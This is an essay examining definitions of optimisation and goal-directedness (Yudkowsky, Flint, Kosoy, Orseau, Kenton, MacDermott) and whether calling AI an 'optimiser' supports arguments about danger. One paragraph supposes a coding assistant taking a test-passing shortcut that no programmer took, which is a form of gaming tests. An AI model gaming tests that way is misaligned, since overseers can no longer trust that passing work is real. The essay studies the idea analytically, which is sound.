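In one respect, the comparison overstates how informative "optimisation process" is. Mathematicians agree on what "linear" means, and many theorems apply to any linear rule. For example, a linear rule that turns three measurements into two scores must give the same scores to some different sets of measurements. A bank that uses such a rule to score loan applicants can know this before seeing any of them.

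There is no comparable agreement about optimisation processes. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by its tendency to reach a small set of target configurations from many different starting points, even if disturbed on the way. Yudkowsky's measure depends instead on how improbable the outcome is. Some people who use the term even count water running downhill as an optimisation process. Others object that nobody can give water a new target, whereas we can train an animal to like different things, or change what natural selection favours by changing the environment. When someone on the forum LessWrong asked *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, someone replied that the exact answer is an open research question, but that roughly, a thing is more like an optimiser the more reliably it reaches its target whatever the starting point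 and the obstacles.

Unlike "linear", "optimiser" also suggests a purpose. A person who hears that a machine is an optimiser may well expect it to resist being switched off, but nobody expects that of a machine because its equations are linear. So the label can mislead people if they accept it in a weak sense and then draw conclusions from a stronger one.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao accuses people who fear AI of using a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. He complains that people use the same vague words, such as "intention", for thermostats, paperclip maximisers and inscrutable "god intelligences". He thinks the word makes sense for a thermostat, where setting a comfortable temperature aligns its very simple intention with his own. He also calls optimisation theory a "philosophically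 nonsensical frame" for the behaviour of beings that have experiences, but he defers his argument for that.

Rao's test is whether there is "something it is like" to be the machine, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for having experiences. If there isn't, Rao thinks, talk of superintelligence refers to nothing, and AI poses only ordinary engineering risks. Natural selection is a difficult case for this view because it presumably has no experiences, yet it has produced viruses that kill millions of people. A sufficiently powerful search through designs for machines might also produce something deadly, whether or not the search had experiences.

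Rao's complaint about shifting words doesn't depend on his view of experience. If "optimiser" is used in a sense that fits thermostats, calling an AI an optimiser doesn't show that AI is a special danger, just as it wouldn't if the sense fitted pinball machines.

### Survival of the fittest

Critics of Darwin's theory have long made a similar charge. Kloumann and Tygert noted that "survival of the fittest" is circular if "the fittest" are whichever organisms survive.

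Philosophers of biology often reply that fitness is a propensity, a tendency that a thing can have without ever showing it. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Likewise, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it tends to have in its environment, which can differ from the number it actually has. If a falling rock kills one of two identical mice before it can breed, the other leaves more offspring but was no fitter.

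On this reading, the theory can yield predictions. Suppose half the mice on a field of dark lava have dark fur and half have pale fur, and young mice inherit their parents' fur colour. Owls spot the pale mice more easily, so a biologist estimates that a dark mouse will leave three surviving young on average and a pale mouse two. She can predict that about 60 per cent of the next generation will be dark, and about 69 per cent of the one after that. If the population is large and the proportion of dark mice falls instead, her estimate or one of her other assumptions is wrong. In a small population, the fall may be due to chance.

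How much this explains depends on how she made the estimate. If she only counted last year's young, she has shown that the dark mice's success is consistent from year to year. If she based the estimate on how well owls can see each kind of mouse, she has also explained that success and can predict that it will end if pale sand covers the lava.

The average number of offspring is not always the right measure of fitness either. Suppose each member of one type leaves two offspring every year, while each member of another leaves one in bad years and three in good ones. If good and bad years are equally common, both types average two. But after one good year and one bad year, the steady type has multiplied by four and the variable type only by three. Biologists therefore need a more careful definition than the average, and they have to derive it from the theory of how populations grow instead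 of simply calling the winner fitter.

The slogan also rests on an empirical claim. Natural selection can change a population only if its members differ in ways that affect their chances of reproducing and their offspring tend to inherit those differences. If young mice were no more like their parents than like any other mouse, the owls could eat pale mice for ever without making the population darker.

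### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle has faced the same charge more recently. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) summarises it as the claim that the brain seeks to minimise surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the brain's model of the world gives to what its senses report. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprise of 3 bits. Free energy is the surprise plus a penalty for any gap between what the brain believes about the causes of the event and what it should believe given its model, so it is never less than the surprise.

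Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it rained last night. He also thinks the lawn has a 0.8 chance of being wet if it rained, and a 0.2 chance if it didn't. He then sees that the lawn is wet. His model gave this a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 1 bit. If he still thinks the chance of rain was 0.5, the penalty is 0.32 bits and the free energy is 1.32 bits. If he raises his estimate to 0.8, as probability theory requires, the penalty disappears and the free energy falls to 1 bit. An organism can also reduce surprise by acting, for instance by moving to a place where it will sense what its model makes probable.

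As with the trivial utility function, a theorist who may choose the model after seeing an animal's behaviour can always pick one that made the behaviour probable. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* raises a similar worry. The principle supposedly covers several well-known theories of the brain, but its applications assume different models, approximations and roles for neurons, so it is hard to say what the principle rules out.

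One defence is to concede that the principle rules nothing out. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* distinguishes a principle, which is a set of consistent statements in a formal mathematical system, from a theory, which links such statements to things we can observe. Only a theory can make a wrong prediction. The more general terms are "framework" and "hypothesis". A framework supplies concepts and mathematical results for building descriptions, and we judge it by whether those descriptions are useful. A hypothesis is a claim that a particular description fits some part of the world, and we judge it by whether it is true. Linear algebra is a framework, and "this spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it" is a hypothesis that uses it.

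*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) defends the free energy principle but accepts that it is "(almost) tautological". It compares the principle to the principle of least action in physics, from which nobody can learn how to throw a ball, but which provides what they need to simulate a particular throw. On this account, the free energy principle is a general description of "things" that the theorist has defined in a particular way. As mathematics it can't be falsified, but it may be falsifiable to the extent that its postulates refer to a particular class of real phenomena.

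*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) agrees that experiments can't refute the principle, but rejects the comparison with least action. Physicists who use least action also claim that real physical systems move in ways that can be derived from an action. If most systems didn't, that claim would be false and the mathematics would be a curiosity. A closer comparison, on this view, is Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in a certain class of mathematical systems to a conserved quantity. The free-energy principle similarly links two mathematical descriptions of a system, provided that all influence between its inside and outside passes through a boundary and that its overall statistics stay the same while energy flows through it. It takes evidence to show that a living brain meets these conditions, even approximately.

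*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers still doubt whether active inference, the account of behaviour built on the principle, is falsifiable, because its predictions differ too little from those of other theories. A theory can make predictions and still have this problem. If two theories both predict that a man will raise his estimate of rain when he sees a wet lawn, seeing him do so, however often, gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

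An advocate of the optimiser label can run into the same problem. Suppose she predicts that a coding assistant will keep trying to make a program pass its tests. This could be false, so it is a hypothesis. But someone who thinks the assistant has only learned to imitate programmers would predict the same thing, since programmers also keep trying. To support her view over his, she needs a case where the two views predict different behaviour, such as a shortcut that would pass the tests but that no programmer in the training data took.

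If the speaker allows any objective, "AI systems are optimisation processes" belongs to a framework, and no experiment could count against it. A critic then has good reason to reject it as a premise in an argument about danger, but not to reject the prediction about the shortcut, just as the matrix for the three-state machine is no reason to doubt a measurement showing that a spring is linear.

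## How can optimisation be defined by its effects on the world?

Yudkowsky's measure and a later definition by Alex Flint both describe optimisation in terms of what an observer could see happening around a system. The observer doesn't need to know anything about the inside of the system.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky's measure requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and the probability each would have without any optimisation. The total probability of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached is p. The score in bits is −log₂ p, which is the number of times you have to halve 1 to get p.

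Suppose a greenhouse has ten on–off controls for its vents, lamps and heaters, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, settings. A program chooses one, and the owner ranks the settings by the weight of tomatoes they produce. Assume all settings are equally likely by default. If the program picks the fourth best, four settings are at least as good as its choice, so p is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits. The best setting scores 10 bits and the worst scores 0.

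A program that picks at random scores at least 1 bit half the time and at least 2 bits a quarter of the time, with an average of about 1.4 bits. Luck can also produce a very high score. A woman who wins a lottery at odds of 14 million to one has reached the top of her ranking, which scores nearly 24 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky explains the measure at length, suggests judging a plan by its expected utility if we know its likely consequences or can observe them many times. The score then depends on what share of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. The woman's ticket was no better a bet than any other, so her choice of ticket scores 0.

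The measure also ignores time and resources. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if we disregard these, the best method is usually to try everything. A program that tried each of the 1,024 settings for a season would be certain to score 10 bits, but it would take about a thousand years. Yudkowsky answers that intelligence is efficient optimisation, so he would measure it by dividing the score by the resources used. By this standard he calls evolution stupid, even though it produced butterflies, which human engineers still can't build.

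### What has to be fixed beforehand

If the owner ranks the settings after seeing which one the program chose, and puts that one at the top, the program scores 10 bits whatever it does, even if it kills the plants. This is the trivial utility function again. *Measuring Optimization Power* raises the problem by asking how we know that no mind wanted the random-looking sequence a coin produces over 30 flips. A ranking with that sequence at the top gives the coin 30 bits, but it takes 30 bits to write the ranking down. The case is different if the next 30 flips produce the same sequence, because the ranking was made before those flips and the chance of a match is about one in a billion.

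An onlooker often has some freedom to choose the ranking, but not complete freedom. Suppose the owner writes down 16 rankings in advance, by tomato weight, fuel bill, ripeness and so on, and afterwards uses whichever makes the program look best. On any one ranking, a random choice of setting has a 1 in 256 chance of scoring 8 bits or more. The chance that it does so on at least one of the 16 is therefore at most 16 in 256, or 1 in 16, which corresponds to 4 bits. We should therefore deduct 4 bits from the program's score when she chooses among 16 rankings afterwards. If she may put any of the 1,024 settings at the top, the deduction is 10 bits, which reduces even the highest possible score to zero.

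She also has to settle what counts as a possible outcome. Extra detail doesn't change the score if it doesn't affect the tomatoes. Two more switches that do nothing would turn 1,024 settings into 4,096 and the best four into the best 16, so the score would still be 8 bits. But if the plants get water only when both new switches are on, three-quarters of the 4,096 settings produce no tomatoes, and the same choice as before, with the water on, scores 10 bits. Similarly, Yudkowsky's Toyota Corolla scores far higher when we compare it with every arrangement of its atoms than when we compare it only with other working vehicles.

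Finally, she has to specify the baseline probabilities. If the installers leave the controls at one of the best four settings half the time, the program's choice of the fourth best scores only 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, assumes a default distribution of this kind. This distribution can represent what we expect if we don't act, or if we take some default action. These might differ a good deal in the greenhouse, where not acting would leave the vents as they are and the default action might be to shut them for the night.

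Yudkowsky used the baseline to explain why people in 2008 were still saying that AI had made no progress. They gave a machine credit only for improving on solutions that were obvious to a human, although those solutions could be far out of reach for a snail, or even a chimpanzee.

Physics limits how detailed a ranking can usefully be. Suppose a machine forces a switch to "on", whichever way it was set before. This removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but the second law of thermodynamics requires that uncertainty to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. The result is an improvement for anyone who cares about the switch and not the photon. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, an agent that cared about everything equally could never optimise at all. So a machine is unlikely to do well by a ranking that covers every detail of the world, unless someone writes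 the ranking after seeing what the machine does.

Even with everything fixed, a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisation processes, and a reader objected that this depends on what an optimiser would have done. Suppose the only program on the market always finds one of the two best settings. If the owner finds the controls at the fourth-best setting, that scores 8 bits, but she can be certain that the program didn't put them there. To weigh the evidence, she has to compare how probable that exact setting is with the program and without it.

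### Is there anything that does not optimise?

In a discussion on LessWrong, someone asked for an example of a phenomenon that is not an optimisation in Yudkowsky's sense. Another member replied that this was like asking for something without a weight, because everything optimises to some degree. On this view, a pebble hardly optimises at all, while an animal is moderately good at spreading its genes.

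The questioner objected that a scale can have a zero, and that it would be clearer to say that a thing with a score of zero isn't an optimisation process. The reply was that almost nothing scores exactly zero. For example, the presence of an object will nearly always make a tiny difference to the expected number of electoral votes that somebody will win in the next US presidential election. If the object lowers the expected number, it is optimising for the opposite result.

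This measure differs from Yudkowsky's, which never goes below zero, and under it very little is needed to count as an optimiser. For example, a pebble that might trip a campaign worker counts as optimising for the other candidate.

Claims about degree can still be informative, as claims about temperature are. The greenhouse owner could check the claim "This program scores 8 bits by weight of tomatoes", and it would be false of most programs.

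The comparison with weight fails in one respect: unlike a suitcase's weight, a pebble's score depends on which ranking is used. The pebble does nothing for the tomatoes, but it scores perfectly on a ranking that puts "the pebble lies exactly here" at the top. Saying that optimisation comes in degrees therefore answers the complaint that everything is an optimiser only if the speaker also says which ranking they mean. An argument that AI is dangerous would need to show that the AI scores highly on a ranking that covers a large part of the world. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this in *Optimization*, where he says that an AI with very little ability to steer the future could do humanity neither much harm nor much good.

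### Flint's optimising systems

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system without using baseline probabilities. It considers a closed physical system, which contains everything relevant, and all the ways the system's parts could be arranged. A small set of these arrangements is the target, and a larger set that contains the target is the basin of attraction. The system is an optimising system if it tends to move into the target from anywhere in the basin, even if something disturbs it on the way.

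The system has to include both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on. To apply this to building a house, Flint imagines a sealed chamber that holds the builders, their food and beds, a power supply, the materials and a blueprint. The builders have instructions and a reason to follow them. Left alone, the contents of the chamber tend towards an arrangement that includes a house matching the blueprint. If an intruder takes down a few walls at night, the builders rebuild them in the morning.

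It is easy to say who builds a house, but a tree can't be divided into a part that does the growing and a part that only gets bigger. Flint therefore prefers to ask whether a whole system is an optimising system, and thinks the question of whether a particular part is an optimiser may have no answer.

| System | Target | Disturbance that makes no difference | Disturbance that does |
|---|---|---|---|
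| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | A push back up the slope | Turning the ball into a cube |
| Team building a house | House that matches the blueprint | Removing walls overnight | Scrambling the atoms of the builders |
| Billiard balls in motion | No small set of final positions | – | Moving one ball a few inches |

Billiard balls fail the test because moving one of them will probably leave them all in quite different places when they stop. A satellite also fails because, if we nudge it, it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

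*The ground of optimization* also applies the definition to a short program that finds the square root of 2. The program starts with an estimate x of 1 and adjusts it to minimise (x² − 2)². At each step it subtracts 0.001 times the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from x. The slope at 1 is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates rise slowly towards 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next one is 2.916, and the estimates fall slowly to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if their data were overwritten like this.

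The program reaches 1.414 only from some starting numbers, although the essay says it can start from any number. If x starts at −1, the program ends at −1.414, which is also a square root of 2. If x starts at 0, the slope is zero and the program stops at once. If x starts at 30, the next estimate is about −78, the one after that is about 1,800, and the numbers keep growing. The basin for 1.414 includes every number between 0 and about 15. The essay's mistake shows that where a basin ends is a matter of fact, and that people can be wrong about it, but it does not undermine the definition.

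For the same reason, Flint's definition is harder to trivialise than Yudkowsky's measure. We can say that the robot that twitched left, right, right (LRR) had LRR as its target, but the definition also requires it to reach LRR after a disturbance. If someone forces the first twitch to the right, no later twitch can make the sequence LRR. A lottery winner doesn't meet the definition either, since she would almost certainly have lost if one ball had bounced differently.

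A process can be reliable without being precise. If the greenhouse program always ends up in the better half of the settings, no matter how often the owner resets the controls, it is reliable but may score only 1 bit.

The definition still leaves the speaker some choices. The target must be small compared with the basin, so we need a way to compare their sizes, which brings back part of the problem of choosing a baseline. We also have to decide which features of the system to look at. Flint says that a billiard table shows no robustness of any kind, but friction always brings the balls on a real table to rest, and if somebody knocks one of them, they come to rest a little later. So if we describe the balls by their speeds as well as their positions and take "nothing is moving" as the target, the table is an optimising system.

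Almost anything with friction would meet the definition in this way. In an extreme case that Flint discusses, any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and its contents, including the builders, decay into a uniform gas. One of Flint's suggestions is to count a system if it approaches its target up to some time T. This time limit excludes the decay of the house but not the billiard balls, which stop within a minute. To exclude them, the speaker has to name the target in advance and define it by the balls' positions.

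### Attractors and learning

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued in a review posted under *The ground of optimization* that the definition's clause about disturbances is redundant. If a push leaves the ball inside the valley, it only moves the ball to another point in the basin, and the definition already requires the ball to reach the bottom from every such point. If the push sends the ball over the rim, the definition sets no requirement for what happens next. Her criticism seems right for any finite number of pushes that change only the state of the system. So the clause is a useful reminder of how to test for a basin, but it doesn't exclude anything that the rest of the definition allows.

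Kosoy says that without the clause, the definition is simply that of an attractor, a standard idea in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and stays close to if slightly disturbed. Flint acknowledges the connection but wonders whether mathematicians have studied attractors that involve only some of a system's dimensions. For example, a marble in a long level gutter settles at the lowest point across the gutter but may stop anywhere along it. Kosoy replies that such attractors are completely standard too.

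That is a fair objection to any claim of novelty, but it doesn't make the definition empty. If anything, it helps answer the charge of vagueness, because "attractor" has a settled meaning and many systems have no small attractor. But Kosoy concludes that the essay's value must then lie in its applications, and finds some of these poorly justified.

The main complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. Kosoy describes agency as optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in a class of possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A good household robot, for example, could find the kitchen in a house it had never seen, whereas a ball just rolls to the bottom of the valley it is in. Kosoy thinks this matters to what counts as AI risk. If optimisation were the whole danger, the same category would have to include pandemics, runaway global warming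 and the bubbles of altered vacuum that a particle accelerator might conceivably set off. Bacteria optimise for infection in this sense, and a vacuum bubble optimises for expansion, but protecting against each of them requires quite different measures.

Flint's essay treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimising systems. For example, it counts a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place as an agent, and a tree as an optimising system that isn't one. Kosoy replies that the essay never explains the difference, and that a tree is not an AI. Kosoy agrees that systems nobody designed as agents can be dangerous, but thinks this is because agency can arise without anyone designing it, not because some AI systems fall halfway between agents and non-agents.

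A defender of the definition could try to describe learning as a very wide basin. Since the system includes its surroundings, the same robot in two different houses counts as two starting points. If the robot can find the kitchen in any of a million houses, all million starting points belong to the basin. This seems a reasonable way to distinguish the robot from a ball, whose surroundings can vary only slightly before it ends up somewhere else. But it makes Kosoy's distinction a matter of degree, and we can't tell from the definition alone how wide a basin has to be before the risks of AI arise.

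Kosoy also objects, with less emphasis, that a target set only sorts states into good and bad, while a utility function allows for better and worse. Flint runs into this difficulty in the example of a person trying to make money. There is no largest bank balance, so the system has no final target and keeps moving to higher balances. *Optimization*, a guide to agent foundations by the research group Dovetail, avoids the problem by defining an optimising system as one whose path goes up a given ordering of states. This definition combines Yudkowsky's ranking with Flint's picture of a system that changes over time. It also counts more systems as optimising, because a system's path can go up an ordering for a while without the system having any tendency to return to that path after a disturbance.

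### Water running downhill

A stream is a useful test of how broad these definitions are. Its score on Yudkowsky's measure depends almost entirely on the baseline. Suppose that the lake at the foot of a hill covers one part in 1,024 of the land, and that we rank lower places as better. If the baseline makes a raindrop equally likely to end up anywhere, a drop that reaches the lake scores 10 bits. If the baseline includes gravity, so that nearly every drop reaches the lake, it scores roughly 0.

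The baseline has to leave out the workings of the system we are measuring, so it isn't obvious that gravity belongs in it. If we always included those workings, a chess computer would score 0 as well, because somebody with its code and enough time could work out that it was going to win. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky remarked that to a much greater mind, chess might look like a pointless exercise that a simple program can solve. A reader concluded that draughts would then need no optimisation, since a program now plays it perfectly, and thought this showed that the argument had gone wrong. Leaving out the system is easy for a chess computer, since we can imagine a player who makes legal moves at random, but it is much less clear what water would do if it didn't run downhill.

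The stream and lake more clearly form an optimising system under Flint's definition, though a weak one. The land that drains into the lake is the basin, the lake is the target, and if we carry a bucket of water back up the slope and empty it, the water runs down again. The system is weak because water will collect for years in a hollow halfway down if it can't overflow the edge. Flint makes the same point by adding a robot to the ball in the valley. A barrier across the slope stops the ball alone, but the robot can lift it over. Flint places the cases between the ball and the robot on a continuous scale, with no line where optimisation begins.

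A LessWrong member who denied that water optimises anything objected that a quantity can rise steadily without anything optimising it. For example, a country's economy may grow every year without the country maximising its output. This is a good objection to calling a process an optimisation merely because some number keeps going up. It has less force against Flint, who would ask whether the economy returns to the same path after a shock.

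Another member objected that nobody can give water a new target, and called the missing property retargetability. He would make an exception for iron balls rolling on a table with movable magnets underneath. Someone replied that water can find the low point of any surface we build, so we can change its target by changing the ground.

Flint also discusses retargetability, and adds the condition that the change which redirects the system should be microscopic. A farmer who wants to send a stream somewhere else has to dig a channel about as large as the stream. A programmer who wants the robot to take the ball to the top of the valley instead of the bottom may need to alter only one sign in its code. A tree is somewhere between the two, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean changing the DNA in all of its cells. Flint treats retargetability as a further measurement and not a requirement,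 so water still qualifies. But this difference between water and a robot matters a great deal to anyone who worries about AI, because if so small a change can redirect a powerful system, a small mistake might do so too.

So Flint's definition is broad, but it isn't empty as long as the target is specified first. It applies to streams and trees but not to satellites, the final positions of billiard balls or, Flint argues, the cap on a bottle of water. It also distinguishes some AI systems from others. According to Flint, a robot that carries a ball to a particular spot is an optimising system, but a network that only identifies faces in photographs is not. Both can be described with linear algebra, so that description doesn't distinguish them. As with the pinball machines, though, belonging to such a broad class isn't evidence that a system is dangerous.

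Dovetail's *Defining optimization* points out that even a correct formal definition might not let us tell in practice whether a given system qualifies. Flint's definition has this problem with any large AI system. An engineer can delete a file that a coding program has half finished, or move the program to an unfamiliar computer, and see whether it still produces working software. But she can try only a few of the possible disturbances, and a basin that looks wide in her tests may end just beyond them. The square-root program's basin, for example, looks wide to anyone who has tried 1, 3 and 10 but not 30.

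## When does a goal predict a system better than a list of its responses?

A list of a system's past responses doesn't cover a situation that an engineer has never tried. To predict what the system will do there, she can suppose that it has a goal and work out what would serve that goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means "treating it as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. In his view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He contrasted the intentional stance with the physical stance, a more laborious method that predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

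Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate the difference with a stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo, the program DeepMind built to play the board game go. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network plays well even without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. So a goal can be a good description of a system that does no searching.

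### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot moves left, right, up or down on a ten-by-ten grid, and always makes the same move from a given cell. Picking one of four moves takes 2 bits, so a full table of its responses for all 100 cells takes 200 bits. If the robot always takes a shortest route to one particular cell, we can name that cell instead, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

The name is useless without a planner, a procedure that finds a route to a given cell. There are usually several shortest routes across an open floor, so we have the planner always move the robot sideways until it reaches the goal's column, and then up or down. Without such a rule, we would need one more bit for each of the 81 cells outside the goal's row and column, where two moves are equally good.

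The goal saves about 193 bits, so it gives the shorter description if we can write the planner in fewer bits than that. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the table is much shorter for a single robot on this floor. But we need to write the planner only once, however many robots there are and however large the floor is.

| What we are describing | Response tables | Goals and planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 100 cells | 200 bits | 1,007 bits |
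| 10 robots with different goals, 100 cells | 2,000 bits | 1,066 bits |
| 1 robot, 10,000 cells | 20,000 bits | 1,013 bits |

There are 2²⁰⁰ possible tables for the small floor, or about 10⁶⁰, and only 100 of them match what this planner would do for some goal. So the claim that the robot is heading for a cell in this way is false for almost every table, whereas a trivial utility function would fit any of them.

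The goal also helps with prediction. Suppose the robot starts in the bottom left corner, moves right six times and then up. An observer who knows the planner can infer that the goal is in column 7, above the bottom row. The robot will go right from any cell left of column 7 and left from any cell right of it, so she can predict its move in 84 cells where she has never seen it. Someone who relies on a table has seen seven entries and knows nothing about the other 93.

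If a wall blocks the robot's usual route, an observer who predicts from its goal will expect a detour, provided that the robot can detect the wall. An observer who predicts from the table of its past responses will expect it to keep pushing against the wall. Either could be right. The manufacturer may have run the planner once, for the open floor, and stored only the answers in the robot. That robot would behave exactly like one that plans each move until the layout changed. A goal can summarise past behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong prediction when the surroundings change.

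A goal doesn't help predict a robot whose moves were chosen at random. If the robot picks a new random move each time, recording each move takes 2 bits on average, and neither a table nor a goal can reduce this. If the manufacturer filled in a table at random and the robot follows it, an observer can predict the robot's move in any cell where she has already seen it move, but a goal won't help her predict its moves in the other cells.

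### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation of probability. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a utility function that it optimises, perhaps imperfectly. An observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. She then watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

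P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the moves she saw under the agent descriptions, and D is the same average under the device descriptions. Averaging penalises flexibility because a set of descriptions that could fit almost any behaviour has its probability spread across many behaviours, with little on the one that occurred.

They tested the method on a simulated triangle in a maze with four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move could depend on the triangle's last move and on what was in the cell in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations and 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, deterministic rules. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The table below converts their results into the number of bits needed to record the moves under each kind of description, where fewer bits mean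 better prediction.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The ten bits saved on the trip to the magenta balloon correspond to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's behaviour, because a triangle without a goal would be unlikely to reach such an inaccessible place at all.

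The triangle that changes balloons counts as an agent only if the description lets goals change. With a fixed goal, the agent description needs 133 bits, more than the device description. If goals could change at every step without penalty, they would fit almost any behaviour, so Orseau and colleagues give a change of goal a low probability, which falls further over time. This is a reasonable way to treat a system whose goals develop, as Goertzel expects the goals of advanced AI to do. Goals remain useful for prediction as long as they change much less often than the system acts.

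The results depend on which descriptions the observer considers. One could say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but the only goals considered were balloons. In the random run, guessing each of the 100 moves with a probability of one in four takes 200 bits, which is better than either description in the table. Yet the method gave the device a probability of 92 per cent, because it allowed only those two options. So "probably an agent" means only that the goals considered did better than the rules considered.

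### What would it do if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method has little data to use when a system makes only one choice between two options, since its whole table is then one bit long. They also object that the method considers only what the system actually does. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but by accident.

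"Discovering Agents" defines an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

To show how to test this, they imagine a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse goes left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it goes left, the chance is 0.3. An experimenter can change the setup and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials. If she puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will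 also go left if she leaves the cheese odds unchanged but makes the floor icy enough that the mouse slips three times in four.

Further interventions show what the mouse cares about. Suppose the experimenter gives it the same amount of cheese wherever it ends up. If it then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can also make its choice irrelevant by carrying it to a random square whatever it does. If moving the cheese still changes which way it turns, the cheese must be affecting it in some way unrelated to the consequences of turning, such as a reflex triggered by the smell.

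A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy usually can't adapt because nothing changes it after training. Likewise, the robot with the stored answers fails the test alone but passes it together with its manufacturer. A trained system would pass on its own if it noticed a change in its environment while running and adapted to it.

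The definition therefore excludes many things that fit a goal only by luck, and it gives us a way to test for them. But it is hard to apply to anything complicated. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals if, among other conditions, every agent chooses optimally after every intervention. A real mouse won't always choose optimally, and without these conditions the procedure may wrongly label other things as decisions.

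### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test in *Discovering Agents* also gives only a yes or a no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, propose a measure of degree instead. They point out that the test's result depends on which parts of a causal model the modeller labels as mechanisms, so the same mouse counts as an agent only if the labels are included.

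Their measure asks how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | O) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. D is a decision, O is what the system observes before making it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The policies π′ model how something pursuing U might behave at different levels of skill. For each average utility a system could achieve, the model is the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of skill. The formula uses whichever model predicts the system best.

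For a single decision, the model chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the model picks the best option more often.

Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, and that getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best model has β = ln 2, which also gives an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. A policy of choosing at random scores 0, and so does any policy for a utility function that it cannot affect.

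MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated grid of 40 cells, where a system has to reach a goal while the wind blows it towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one cell to three, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. With four cells, the score rose slightly to 18.9. When they had a program search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal cells, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the official one did.

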